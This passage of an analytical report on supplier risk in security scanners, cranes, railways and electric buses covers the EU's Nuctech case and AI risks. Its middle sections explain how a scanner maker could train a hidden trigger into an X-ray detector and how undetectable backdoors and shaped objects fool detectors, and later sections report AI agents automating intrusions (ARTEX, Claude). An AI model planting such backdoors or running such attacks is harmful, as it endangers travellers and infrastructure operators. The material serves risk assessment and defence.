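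Nuctech rejects the suspicions. Its representative Robert Bos told the Associated Press that in 20 years of deliveries "we never had issues of breaches or data leaks", SecurityWeek reported. No public evidence contradicts him, although a company might not know about every leak and would have little reason to disclose one.

### Countries that said no

Lithuania's government blocked a Nuctech subsidiary from supplying equipment to its airports in 2021. Lithuania's intelligence agency had warned that foreign investment could cause the country to lose control over infrastructure and expose it to political influence, according to the NIS Cooperation Group. The detailed reasons are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agency knew something specific about the scanners.

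Belgium's finance ministry excluded Nuctech from a tender for customs scanners on the advice of a national security agency. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, ruled on the dispute in May 2023. Belgian customs already used some of the company's machines, but these were not connected to one another or to a central system, whereas the new ones would have joined a data network. The security agency thought that depending on a powerful state that used economic ties for political ends was inherently risky, and that the network made the risk particularly high. Belgium based its decision on the combination of the supplier's country and the machines' connections, and did not claim to have found a backdoor.

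In Canada, the concern was the use of Nuctech scanners in embassies. In 2020 the government chose the company for a deal worth up to 6.8 million Canadian dollars to supply X-ray equipment to 170 embassies and other missions. After a public backlash, the government commissioned a review from the consulting firm Deloitte and then abandoned the deal. An embassy scanner is small and may never connect to a customs database, but it examines the belongings of visitors to a place that foreign intelligence services want to watch. The review considered whether Canada should buy the equipment, and it did not reveal any spying through a Nuctech scanner.

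The US Commerce Department put Nuctech on its Entity List in December 2020. The official notice said that Nuctech's equipment performed less well and so hampered American efforts to stop the smuggling of nuclear and other radioactive materials. Spying was not the stated reason, although people often cite the listing as a judgement on it. The listing restricts what American companies can export to Nuctech but does not stop other countries from buying its scanners.

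### The subsidy case

The EU's main proceeding against Nuctech falls under its Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which took effect in 2023 and lets the European Commission act when financial support from a foreign government gives a company an unfair advantage in Europe. Commission officials inspected Nuctech's Polish and Dutch offices without warning from 23 to 26 April 2024, and the Commission opened an in-depth investigation on 11 December 2025.

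The European Commission suspects that Nuctech received grants, tax breaks and cheap loans from the Chinese state or banks acting for it. This support may have let the company offer lower prices, win more tenders and discourage rivals from bidding. The Commission's view is preliminary, and Nuctech says it has "always operated independently", according to Xinhua's *Chinese firm Nuctech, China business chamber criticize "unfair" EU foreign subsidy probes* (2025).

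The Commission's notice does not accuse Nuctech of spying, hiding backdoors or stealing data. Even a final decision against the company would establish only that subsidies had distorted the market. The case still has some bearing on security, because customs offices would have fewer suppliers if subsidised prices drove other manufacturers out. The NIS Cooperation Group ranked dependence on a few suppliers as the highest risk.

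A dispute about emails has become as important as the subsidies. During the inspections, officials asked for the mailboxes of certain Chinese citizens who worked for the company in Europe, according to A&O Shearman's *EU foreign subsidy regulation*. The mailboxes were on servers in China that a Chinese parent company managed. Nuctech's European subsidiaries argued that handing over the data would put the group in conflict with Chinese law.

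Two judges refused to suspend the inspection, one at the EU's General Court in August 2024 and another at the Court of Justice in March 2025. Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* (2026) explains that the companies had not shown that complying would cause serious and irreparable harm. The Court of Justice treated possible Chinese fines as a financial loss and found the claims about criminal penalties or lost licences unsupported or too uncertain.

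The main court case, in which the subsidiaries seek to annul the inspection decision, continued with a hearing in April 2026. Nuctech told the judges that it had handed over digital information "under duress", at the risk of breaking China's data security law, according to MLex's *EU court questions Nuctech's 'accessibility' of Chinese information in FSR raid*. *Nuctech's IT choices in focus as EU judges weigh demands* (Crofts, 2026) reports that the Commission's lawyers replied that companies active in Europe had to follow its rules and not hinder investigations.

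Nuctech's lawyers say that Chinese law limits what its European offices can give a European regulator. This argument may help the company in court, but it will not reassure security officials, because it undercuts Nuctech's presentation of itself as an independent business.

### China's order not to cooperate

On 15 May 2026, about a month after the hearing, China's justice ministry and other agencies declared the EU's cross-border measures in the Nuctech case improper and prohibited every organisation and individual from carrying them out or helping to do so. NTD reports that this was the first use of a regulation China enacted in April to counter such foreign demands.

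According to the state-run China Daily (2026), a justice ministry spokesperson said that the EU had asked for broad and unnecessary information and was using its subsidy rules for protectionism. China's announcement also cited its data security rules. The order could strengthen Nuctech's position. In 2025 the company failed to prove that it faced serious punishment for complying, but it can now cite an explicit prohibition. European judges may still decide that a company cannot avoid EU law by keeping its records outside the EU.

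Beijing appears to object to the EU's subsidy investigations in general, so the order is not a sign that Nuctech's servers hold evidence of spying. On 19 August China issued a similar order in the EU's subsidy investigation of JD.com, an online retailer that wants to buy a German electronics chain, according to China Daily's *EU cross-border probe unfair* (2026). That case does not involve scanners. Beijing also threatened countermeasures if the EU continued.

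The General Court had not ruled by mid-June 2026, and the Commission's investigation was still open in July, when the New York Times covered it. Neither has announced an outcome since. The Commission could raise no objection, accept commitments from Nuctech or impose measures to correct the effect of the subsidies. Meanwhile, the investigation does not bar Nuctech from bidding for European contracts, and the scanners it has already sold still need its parts and updates.

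## What artificial intelligence adds to the risk

Updates to a baggage scanner can change the software that decides which bags to flag. In many newer machines, that software includes a machine-learning model, which learns from examples instead of following written rules. This gives the company that trains the model another way to influence the machine after selling it. Large language models also now help outsiders find flaws in equipment and break into it. The maker's identity matters a great deal for the risk from built-in models, but much less for the risk from AI-assisted intruders, because they can attack any company's products.

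### Where the machines use trained models

The NIS Cooperation Group says detection equipment uses AI to pick out threats and specific objects in real time with fewer false alarms. EU aviation policy promotes equipment with automated detection, so airports will probably rely more on AI models.

The case that artificial intelligence adds to the risk is weaker for cranes. Anti-sway control needs only the equations for a pendulum, and a programmable logic controller can run it without a trained model. Machine learning is more useful for interpreting images from a crane's cameras.

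| Function | What the model does | Effect of a wrong result | What may catch the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding prohibited items in X-ray images | Marks and names suspicious shapes | A weapon gets through, or an officer searches a harmless bag | An officer who studies the image |
| Reading container numbers | Turns a photograph into text | The terminal records the wrong container | The check digit at the end of the number |
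| Positioning and steering cranes | Finds containers, trucks or people in camera images | The crane stops needlessly or moves to the wrong place | Fixed limits in the controller; sensors on the spreader |
| Predicting faults | Estimates when a part will fail | A part breaks unexpectedly, or staff replace it too soon | Routine inspection |

X-ray detection deserves the most attention, because a terminal soon notices a misplaced container but nobody reports a knife that got through.

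### Training a model to miss something

An X-ray detector learns from thousands of images in which people have drawn a box around each prohibited item and named it. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model's boxes match the human ones. Someone who controls the training could add images in which a knife lies beside a particular harmless object and has no box. The model would then learn to flag knives except when that object, the hidden trigger, is present.

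Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the trigger. If it appears by chance in one bag in a million, a tester who scans 10,000 bags has only about a 1% chance of including one that contains it, and would notice the failure only if that bag also held a knife. The model would otherwise score as well as one that had not been tampered with.

A backdoor's trigger need not look odd. In *Phantom* (Huo, Ran and colleagues, 2026), the trigger is the way ordinary objects interact in a scene, though the study did not use X-ray images. A model can also pass inspection and have its backdoor become active later. *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (Help Net Security) describes a laboratory demonstration in which the backdoor becomes active only after the buyer adapts the model to its own task. The attack works best if the attacker knows roughly what that task will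 be, as a supplier usually would.

No public evidence shows that any scanner maker has planted a trigger. The experiments establish that a maker could.

### When examining the model is not enough

A customer might hope to find a backdoor by studying the model itself. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that for some models this is computationally infeasible. They consider a company that trains a model for a client and keeps a secret key. The model sorts inputs into two classes, labelled +1 and −1. With the key, the company can turn any input x into a slightly different input x′ that reverses the answer:

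x′ ≈ x, but model(x′) = −model(x)

A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish a model containing it from an honestly trained one. Whether that is possible depends on how much the client can see.

The company can put a backdoor in any model if the client can only submit inputs and read the answers. It adds a hidden check for a digital signature, the mathematical tool that also protects firmware updates, and the model reverses its answer for any input that passes. To find such an input without the company's signing key, the client would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

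A client who can read the model's weights and code might notice that check. For this client, the proofs cover two simpler types of model: those built on random Fourier features, and neural networks with a single hidden layer. The company uses the agreed data and training method, and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, including some about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Nobody has found a fast way to solve these problems or proved that none exists.

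Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must assume it may have a backdoor. That is a sensible rule for buyers, but it goes further than the proofs, which do not show that the many-layered detectors used on X-ray images can hide a backdoor from someone with full access to the model. Activating the backdoor also requires precise changes to the input, and a smuggler controls what is in a suitcase but not the exact brightness of each pixel in the image. An intruder who could edit the image before the model received it could make those changes, but would not need the backdoor because they could erase a knife from the image directly.

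The remedies the paper considers would be of limited use to an airport. A client can check that the company trained the model correctly if both agree on the method and the client supplies the random numbers. This works poorly when the client is paying for the company's expertise, as scanner buyers are. The signature backdoor can survive further training by the client. Adding random noise to every input can neutralise small changes, but only if the client knows roughly how large they will be.

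*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) finds that if an attacker plants a backdoor only by mislabelling training examples, a defender with full access to the model can reconstruct the rule that triggers it. The defender needs as many labelled examples as the attacker used, and can learn the rule by repeating the attacker's training procedure. In tests on four language models, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

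This is reassuring about an outsider who slips mislabelled images into a scanner maker's collection, but much less so about the maker, which also controls the model's weights and the random numbers. Few airports are likely to have the weights, and an airport that has never seen the trigger has no examples of it to learn from.

### Objects shaped to fool the detector

An attacker can also change what goes in the bag instead of tampering with the model. *X-Adv* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) is still the main published experiment on X-ray detectors. Newer attack research, such as work by Huo and colleagues, has concentrated on ordinary camera images.

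Printed patterns that confuse camera software mostly vanish in an X-ray image, so Liu and colleagues relied on shape. They simulated how a scanner would display small metal objects, adjusted the shapes to mislead a detector whose workings they knew, and used a search program to choose positions that did not cover the prohibited item. They then 3D-printed 16 of the objects, packed them in boxes with everyday belongings, and took 80 test images with a commercial scanner of a kind common at stations and airports.

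The researchers measured mean average precision, a score out of 100 that rises as a detector finds and correctly names more items with fewer false alarms. The table shows the results for DOAM, a detector designed for X-ray images, and Faster R-CNN, a general-purpose one. Both were trained separately from the detector used to design the objects.

| Position of the metal objects | DOAM | Faster R-CNN |
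|---|---|---|
| No added objects | 91 | 95 |
| Best position found by the search | 33 | 25 |
| Shifted or turned slightly | 51 | 57 |
| Random position in the bag | 76 | 76 |

Most of the drop came from the metal objects' special shapes rather than from added clutter. In tests on stored images, metal objects without those shapes lowered DOAM's score only from 74 to 68, while the shaped ones lowered it to 23. But the objects' position also mattered a great deal, and a bag's contents can move on the way to the scanner.

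The scores also overstate the danger of the attack because they count any wrong label as a success for the attacker. A scanner that mistakes a folding knife for scissors still alerts the officer. In another test on stored images, the researchers tried to make the detector miss items entirely. The score fell less than in the original attack, to 39, but the detector missed 1,632 items, up from 1,274.

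The researchers ran images from a real scanner through detectors they had trained themselves, because they had no access to the scanner's own detection software, which was a trade secret. The experiment therefore did not test a product in service, although the paper calls it a successful attack on a commercial inspection system. The physical tests covered knives and scissors but not explosives, which airport CT machines identify largely by density.

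Defences helped somewhat. When the researchers added simple patches to the training images, DOAM's score under attack rose from 23 to 47, and its score on normal images barely fell. The strongest defence they tried, on another detector, reached 53. The researchers reported the results to two scanner service companies and an airport, and noted that human inspectors would still make it hard to carry a prohibited item through.

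### Dependence on the maker's data

Anyone who wants to train a rival model, or check the maker's, needs X-ray images. According to *BGM* (2024), a paper on training X-ray detectors, public collections are small because of privacy rules and limited access to scanners, and labelling the images takes experts. The two collections Liu and colleagues used for their tests on stored images held about 8,900 and 45,000 images. A maker that receives its customers' images could collect that many in days from a few busy airports.

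Researchers try to make up for the shortage by staging scans. For *STING-BEE* (2025), an AI model for baggage inspection, they hid a power bank in a travel bag under a metal grid and hangers. They also multiplied images of threats by images of ordinary bags, pixel by pixel. This imitates overlapping objects because each object lets through only a fraction of the X-rays. Staged scans help with known tricks but cannot show how smugglers on a particular route pack their goods this year.

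A scanner's detection model needs new images and retraining as luggage and cargo change, and normally only the maker can provide both. An airport that cuts the maker's connection for security also stops sending the images that would improve the model. If the maker withholds an update, the scanner keeps working but may gradually miss more prohibited items.

A small decline in a scanner's detection rate would be hard to spot. If a new version of the software cut the rate from 95% to 92%, an airport testing 100 bags that each held a prohibited item would find three fewer items on average, which is within ordinary chance variation. The airport would also have trouble telling whether the cause was a deliberate change, a mistake or a model trained mainly on another country's luggage.

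### What European approval tests

Airports can use shared test results to help them judge detection software. The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an intergovernmental body, coordinates common testing of security equipment and publishes the results for each exact configuration. The ECAC (2026) list for security scanners, the machines that screen people, gives each machine's operating procedure, performance standard and separate version numbers for the hardware, system software and detection software. It does not indicate which detection software contains a trained model.

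An airport can check its installed version against the list of tested versions, and a maker that retrains its model cannot simply rely on the old version's result. This is a useful control for models that stay fixed between updates, but a model that kept learning at the checkpoint would soon differ from the one the testers examined.

Some software can change without a new detection test. The June 2026 list has two entries for Nuctech's MW1000AA scanner. The newer entry lists one detection version, 3.7.1, and three versions of the system software. It also records three configuration changes between 2021 and 2025 that the process's management group endorsed as not affecting detection. Skipping the test is reasonable for a new screen layout, but system software may also control network connections and user accounts, so a change that doesn't affect detection can still affect security.

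The manufacturer supplies the configuration details, and the list contains version numbers but no hashes, which would reveal an altered file. A machine could therefore display an approved version number while running different software. The list also doesn't indicate whether testers look for hidden triggers. They measure how well a scanner performs, and a backdoored model would perform well unless the test happened to include its trigger. EU aviation rules deal with cybersecurity separately, requiring airports to identify their critical systems and protect them according to a risk assessment.

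The list also shows that a scanner sold by another company, Shenmutek, has the same system and detection version numbers as Nuctech's MW2000AA. The matching numbers don't prove that the two run the same software, but they may, and a buyer who wanted to avoid Nuctech would have good reason to ask about it.

In its January 2026 assessment of detection equipment, the EU's NIS Cooperation Group acknowledged that AI poses a cybersecurity risk but left AI risks out of scope, suggesting that dedicated experts might study them separately. The assessment's ranking of 13 risks therefore does not show how likely or serious a hidden trigger would be.

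### AI-assisted attacks in the laboratory

AI also affects the security of machines that contain no trained model. The US Coast Guard's specialists thought only an advanced attacker with detailed knowledge of a crane could make it malfunction. Two laboratory tests in 2026 suggest that AI can supply some of that knowledge.

The American consultancy Booz Allen tested AI agents on industrial systems they had not seen before. An agent is a model that can use software tools and carry out a series of steps by itself. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the agents met every objective in eight scenarios and adapted when something blocked them. They reached the control network in just over 16 minutes, starting from a compromised device at the network's edge.

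The security company Forescout used Anthropic's Claude to adapt an existing attack on one model of WAGO programmable logic controller to work on another. Kovacs (2026), in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars*, reports that the process ended with the device permanently disabled. That result would be enough for an attacker who only wanted to stop a machine, though not for one who wanted to control it.

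The Forescout test matters for cranes because differences between machines limit how far one attack can spread, and those differences offer less protection if adapting the attack costs a few hundred dollars each time. But both tests took place under controlled conditions. A working port has people who may notice an intruder and safety devices that don't take commands from the network. Both companies sell security services, so they benefit when customers take the threat seriously.

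### AI-assisted attacks in the field

Real intrusions have become more automated too. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a Chinese state-sponsored operation in which its AI model Claude did 80–90% of the work, according to Paul Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including chemical manufacturers. Testimony published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes a suspected China-linked group that used AI agents to map the networks of Asian technology companies and look for weaknesses.

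The field evidence closest to heavy machinery is a US government advisory from August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) reports that the advisory warned of attackers using AI to write scripts against Siemens S7 controllers exposed to the internet, with energy, water, manufacturing and food among the sectors at risk. Siemens also supplies crane controls, so a port could face this threat whether its crane came from China or elsewhere. Using AI to write a script is a much smaller step than letting an agent run the whole attack, as Booz Allen did in its laboratory.

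On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free tool that lets language models carry out many stages of an intrusion. A user describes a goal in words, and agents turn it into commands. The FBI found that people with "minimal technical expertise" can use it to attack several targets at once (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). Some intrusions took under three hours from the choice of target to privileged access. The tool's developer, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer, denied responsibility for its misuse and took it down, but copies still circulate.

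Criminals and state-backed hackers have both used ARTEX. Attackers stole personal data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, according to the FBI alert reproduced in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026). Microsoft linked Chinese state-backed hackers to the use of ARTEX against ConnectWise, a maker of IT management software. The intruders then tried to sign in to the accounts of more than 2,250 organisations further down the supply chain.

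The FBI's list of affected sectors includes energy and manufacturing but not transport. The cases the FBI describes involve stolen data and accounts, and none involves an intruder moving or stopping machinery. An hours-long nationwide halt to US flights on the day of the alert led to speculation about a link to ARTEX, but *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that no evidence had emerged connecting ARTEX to that or other outages that week.

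The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has since confirmed a wider problem. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (CISA, 2026) says that CISA responded to numerous incidents involving ARTEX and similar tools, some at critical infrastructure organisations. CISA declined to say how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). On 5 December the FBI extended its warning to the whole class of tools, again without naming victims.

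CISA has observed that AI tools have not changed the techniques attackers use or the flaws they target. The tools mainly let attackers work faster and at larger scale. A crane computer with a default password was already vulnerable, but fewer people had the time and skill to find it.

### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders can use the same models. A manufacturer can search its own source code for flaws before attackers find them, and an operator can use AI to watch for unusual traffic. Control networks suit this kind of monitoring because their machines send much the same messages all day. Experts interviewed for *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) said both attackers and defenders were gaining abilities they had lacked.

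AI probably helps owners of old control systems less than it helps attackers, because owners still have to fix a flaw after finding it. Suppose, as an illustration, that attackers need 90 days after a patch is released to build a working attack, and a port waits 120 days for a chance to install the patch. The port is exposed for 30 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the exposure grows to 118 days. The manufacturer could not shorten this exposure by writing patches faster, because the delay comes from the port's schedule.

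Some flaws will never get a patch. *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities* (Lee, 2026) recommends dividing the network into segments, monitoring it closely and using firewalls that block known attacks. Lee works for Cisco, which sells such products, but CISA also recommends segmentation. These measures work equally well whether AI or a person found the flaw.

Chinese rules give suppliers of network products 48 hours to report a flaw to the government. A manufacturer that used AI to find ten times as many flaws would make its products safer once customers installed the patches, but in the meantime it would have to report them all to officials.

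Speed is the hardest problem for operators. ARTEX makes so many attempts that it tends to set off alarms, but it moves faster than most staff can respond. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI therefore wants organisations to automate basic containment, such as isolating a system or cancelling stolen passwords, and let people review the decision afterwards. That makes sense for an office laptop, but on a crane a false alarm could cut off a remote driver in the middle of a lift. The port would have to decide in advance which connections the software may close and make sure the crane stops safely without them.

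## Railway control systems and connected public transport vehicles

Railway engineers have planned for failures for more than a century, and they usually design control systems to stop trains whenever something goes wrong. This makes it hard for a supplier or an intruder to cause a collision, but much easier to bring a network to a standstill.

### How railways keep trains apart

When a signaller asks for a route through a junction, the interlocking checks that the track ahead is empty and that nobody has set a conflicting route. It clears the signal only after it has moved the points, locked them and confirmed their position. It keeps the points locked until the train has passed.

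To detect trains, many railways run a small current through the two rails, which holds a relay closed. When a train's wheels and axles connect the rails, the current bypasses the relay, the relay opens and the interlocking treats the track as occupied. A broken wire or a dead battery also opens the relay. Engineers call this design fail-safe because the likely faults all lead to a red signal.

Newer interlockings are computers, and many run the same calculation on two or three processors and act only if at least two agree. European standards require the most critical functions to fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours, or about 11,000 years. Comparing processors protects against a broken one, but if someone loads the same altered software onto every processor, the comparison won't detect it because they will all produce the same wrong result.

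A red signal cannot stop a driver who misses it, so most main lines also have train protection, which can apply the brakes automatically. Its on-board computer needs to know how far away the train must start braking:

d = v² ÷ 2a

Here v is the speed and a is the deceleration. At 160 kilometres per hour (44 metres per second) and a deceleration of 0.7 metres per second squared, d is about 1.4 kilometres, which is often further than the driver can see. The computer repeats the calculation throughout the journey and applies the brakes if the train is going too fast to stop in time.

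On some lines that use the European Train Control System, the EU standard for train protection, beacons between the rails signal to the onboard computer how far the train may go. On others, a control centre sends that permission by radio. If the radio connection is lost, the train can continue only to the end of its last permission, and some railways make it brake sooner.

A separate on-board computer coordinates the doors, the motors and ordinary braking. It also records faults, and a modern train may send those records to its maker. Emergency brakes generally don't depend on this computer. On most trains, air pressure or an electrical circuit running the length of the train keeps them released, so losing the pressure or cutting the circuit at any point applies them.

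| Layer | What it does | Usual response to a fault | What a malicious supplier might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlocking | Prevents conflicting routes | Signals turn or stay red | Hold signals at red; with altered software, permit a conflicting route |
| Train protection | Brakes if the driver goes too fast or too far | The train brakes | Stop trains; with altered software, fail to brake |
| Radio link | Carries calls and, on some lines, permission to proceed | Trains stop when their permission runs out | Cut communication |
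| On-board computer | Coordinates doors, motors and ordinary braking | The train may not start | Disable the train; copy its operating data |

An attacker can bring trains to a standstill just by triggering a safe response from the safety systems. Causing a collision is harder because the attacker would normally have to defeat the interlocking or the train protection without triggering that response. On 8 October 2022, saboteurs cut cables that the German railway's radio system needed, and trains across northern Germany stopped for about three hours. In August 2023, people in Poland broadcast false emergency-stop signals and halted about 20 trains. The safety systems worked as designed in both cases, and neither attack relied on access through an equipment maker.

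Staff can keep some trains moving at low speed by giving each driver permission individually. If a line normally carries 20 trains an hour and each permission takes ten minutes, only six trains an hour will get through. A disabled train is also a bigger obstacle than a disabled crane, because trains behind it can't pass until someone tows it away.

### Where CRRC and CRSC have sold equipment

The main Chinese suppliers are the state-owned companies CRRC, the world's largest train maker, and China Railway Signal & Communication (CRSC), which makes interlockings and train protection systems. A train maker can normally disable only the trains it built, whereas a signalling supplier might be able to stop every train on a line.

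Transit agencies in Boston, Chicago and Los Angeles ordered metro cars from CRRC or one of its predecessors between 2014 and 2017, and Montreal's commuter network ordered coaches. Melbourne and Sydney run trains that CRRC built with the Australian company Downer. CRRC's European customers include the Porto metro, North Macedonia's railway and the Austrian operator Westbahn.

CRSC has sold much less in these regions. It supplied signalling for Chinese-built sections of the Belgrade–Budapest railway, and it appears to have no comparable contract in North America or Australia. The suppliers best able to stop a Western railway are therefore usually European or Japanese.

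Most public reviews of CRRC's contracts and purchases concerned money or workmanship. In 2020 Germany's competition authority let CRRC buy Vossloh Locomotives after examining the effect on the market. In February 2024 the European Commission began investigating whether subsidies had helped CRRC bid for a Bulgarian contract worth about €610 million, but CRRC withdrew a month later and the case closed without a finding. Boston's transit agency repeatedly took new CRRC cars out of service for faults, and agreed in 2024 to pay up to $148 million more to get the rest built. Philadelphia's agency cancelled its order for 45 coaches that year after long delays. In Melbourne, critics alleged that a parts supplier had used forced Uyghur labour.

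Security had a larger influence on Washington's purchase of new metro cars. After senators objected in 2019 to a possible CRRC bid, the transit agency strengthened the cybersecurity requirements in its tender, and it later chose Hitachi. Congress has since barred most federal transit funding for Chinese rail vehicles.

These reviews produced no published evidence of a backdoor. They don't appear to have included reverse-engineering any train's software, though, so they provide little evidence about whether a backdoor exists.

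A railway can also lose a supplier for reasons unrelated to tampering, as happened in Perth. Western Australia hired Huawei and a local partner in 2018 to build a new radio system for the city's trains. The state ended the contract two years later because American trade restrictions had made it impossible to carry out.

### The Newag trains in Poland

The best-documented case of software disabling trains involves a European manufacturer. In 2022, several Impuls trains made by the Polish company Newag would not start after maintenance at SPS, an independent workshop. Railway Supply's *Hacker scandal involving Newag trains* dates the first press report to June of that year and names Koleje Dolnośląskie, the regional railway of Lower Silesia, as the owner of four of the trains.

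When SPS coupled a working Impuls to one of the stranded trains to tow it, the working train stopped too, according to RAILTARGET. Another Impuls failed in similar circumstances at a workshop in Szczecin. With more than half of the trains out of service, the Lower Silesian railway had to change its timetable and find replacements. Newag attributed the stoppage to a "safety system", but no such system appeared in the 20,000 pages of documentation.

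SPS faced a contractual penalty of several thousand złoty for each day of delay, so it hired Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers. They copied the program from the trains' on-board computers and translated it into a form they could study. They found conditions that stopped a train from moving even though nothing was wrong with it. 404 Media's *Polish hackers repaired trains the manufacturer artificially bricked* reports that one condition was met when the train's satellite positioning had placed it at an independent workshop for a certain number of days. Another was the replacement of certain parts without a manufacturer-approved serial number, according to Techdirt's *Train Maker Sues Hackers For Exposing Dodgy Efforts To Make Train Repairs*. The researchers also reported that one train would show a false compressor fault from a set date.

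Newag denies deliberately blocking its trains and calls the accusation baseless and defamatory. Poland's computer emergency response team found the researchers' analysis credible. The locking conditions the researchers describe are also hard to explain as a programming mistake, because someone had to enter the locations of competitors' workshops. This is strong evidence that somebody added the locks on purpose, though a court has yet to decide who.

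Newag also demanded that the repaired trains leave service, arguing that hackers had altered them and might have made them unsafe. Dragon Sector replied that it had not changed the code and that the trains still ran on their original software, Railway Technology reported. Newag later conceded in its own lawsuit that the researchers had installed no modified software. This badly weakens its safety argument but may help its copyright argument. The EU's highest court has ruled that a lawful buyer may decompile a program (translate it back into readable code) to correct errors. Newag could argue that this ruling does not protect the researchers because they changed no code and therefore corrected no errors.

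Newag's lawsuit against SPS and the researchers opened in Warsaw on 28 August 2024. Newag is claiming almost 6 million złoty (about €1.4 million), according to mjd.id.au (2024), a blog that republished a Polish account of the case. *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*, by Krechetov and Savenkova, reports that the suit alleges both defamation and copyright infringement. SPS prepared a counterclaim for an apology and compensation. Polish prosecutors and the competition authority took up the matter separately. No final judgment has been reported.

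The case shows that code hidden in a train's computer can disable the train while leaving its brakes and the signalling intact. Disconnecting the trains from outside networks would not have helped. Dragon Sector explained that Impuls software cannot be updated over a mobile network or the internet, and the locks used only the train's own clock, position and parts list.

The Impuls case is not evidence about Chinese manufacturers, because the trains' manufacturer was from the same country as its customers and, if the researchers are right, its motive was to win repair work. A rule against Chinese trains would not have kept the Impuls out. The case does make a hidden lock in a Chinese train more plausible, since it shows that an established manufacturer's trains can contain one. It also shows how hard such a lock would be to find in advance. The Impuls locks were found because they activated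 in a workshop, where people were already looking for a fault, whereas a lock meant for a crisis would give no such warning.

### Ruter's test of a Yutong bus

In 2025, Ruter, the public transport authority for Oslo and the surrounding county of Akershus, tested a new electric bus from the Chinese company Yutong and a three-year-old electric bus from the Dutch company VDL. It drove them into a disused mine to isolate them from outside signals. Ruter published the results that October in *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*.

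The Yutong bus could receive software updates through a mobile connection that used a Romanian SIM card. The connection gave the manufacturer access to the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. Changing the VDL bus's software required a physical connection, according to ScandAsia's *Oslo transit authority tests cyber risks in Chinese electric buses*.

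Ruter also found limits to the danger. The bus's cameras could not send pictures out because they had no internet connection, and nobody could drive the bus remotely (Fortune, 2025). The bus's critical systems had only one external link, which made them fairly easy to isolate. Ruter began adding a mechanism to delay incoming signals so that its staff could examine an update before it reached the bus, though the delay would help against a harmful update only if staff could tell what the update did.

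The testers also found vulnerabilities outside the bus, in a Chinese update platform that Yutong and other companies used. The platform's provider fixed the vulnerabilities after the testers reported them.

The comparison between the two buses is weaker evidence about Chinese origin than it seems. The buses differed in age as well as country, and manufacturers everywhere have been adding remote updates to newer vehicles. A new Dutch bus might have had the same kind of connection, and an older Yutong might have had none. Ruter would have needed to test new buses from several countries to separate the effect of age from that of origin. According to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security*, Ruter described the exposure as a concern for connected buses in general and reported no case of a manufacturer stopping one.

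RSIS's *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from a Singaporean research institute, summarises Yutong's reply. The company called the finding "technically impossible". It said that its update system had no physical connection to steering, propulsion or braking, that operators had to approve every update, and that updates affected only comfort, displays and diagnostics. It also said it stored data from its EU buses at an Amazon data centre in Frankfurt.

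This reply does not fully answer Ruter, which had found that the manufacturer could access the battery and power supply. A bus can lose power even if the manufacturer cannot access its steering or brakes. However, Ruter's public account describes what the connection made possible and does not report that anyone stopped the bus by remote command. A joint demonstration with Yutong's engineers could probably settle the dispute in a day.

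Removing the SIM card would block remote deactivation but also disable other connected services, according to Sustainable Bus' *Denmark examines potential cybersecurity gap in Chinese-made electric buses, The Guardian reports*. Breivik and Tjomsland (2026) argue in *ITS Norway mener* that adding or removing one SIM card does not solve the security problem. Tjomsland is a researcher on Lion Cage, the project behind the test.

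By August 2026, 305 of Ruter's 1,401 buses were Chinese-made, and Oslo had another 76 on order, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Frp krever Kina-stopp for nye busser i Oslo*. If all 305 stopped, Ruter would lose about 22% of its fleet. Outside tunnels, other buses could usually drive around the stranded ones, so the disruption would be smaller than on a railway that lost the same share of its trains.

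### Follow-up checks in Denmark and Britain

Denmark is more exposed than Oslo. Movia, the country's largest public transport company, had 613 electric buses in daily service in 2025. Chinese manufacturers made 420 of them, including 262 by Yutong, according to *Opdateret faktanotat fra Movia om kinesiske elbusser* (2025), a file from Copenhagen's finance department (Økonomiforvaltningen). Movia expected the Chinese share to reach 80% by the summer of 2027.

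Movia had asked Denmark's civil-protection agency about the risk before Ruter published its test. The agency answered in September 2025 that it knew of no case in which anyone had remotely deactivated an electric bus. It told Movia to consider whether an attacker could disable some or all of the fleet through one compromised component shared by many buses, and added that any component could have such a flaw, whoever made it. It also advised Movia to assess whether its manufacturers were high-risk suppliers, considering their ownership and laws such as China's 2017 intelligence law.

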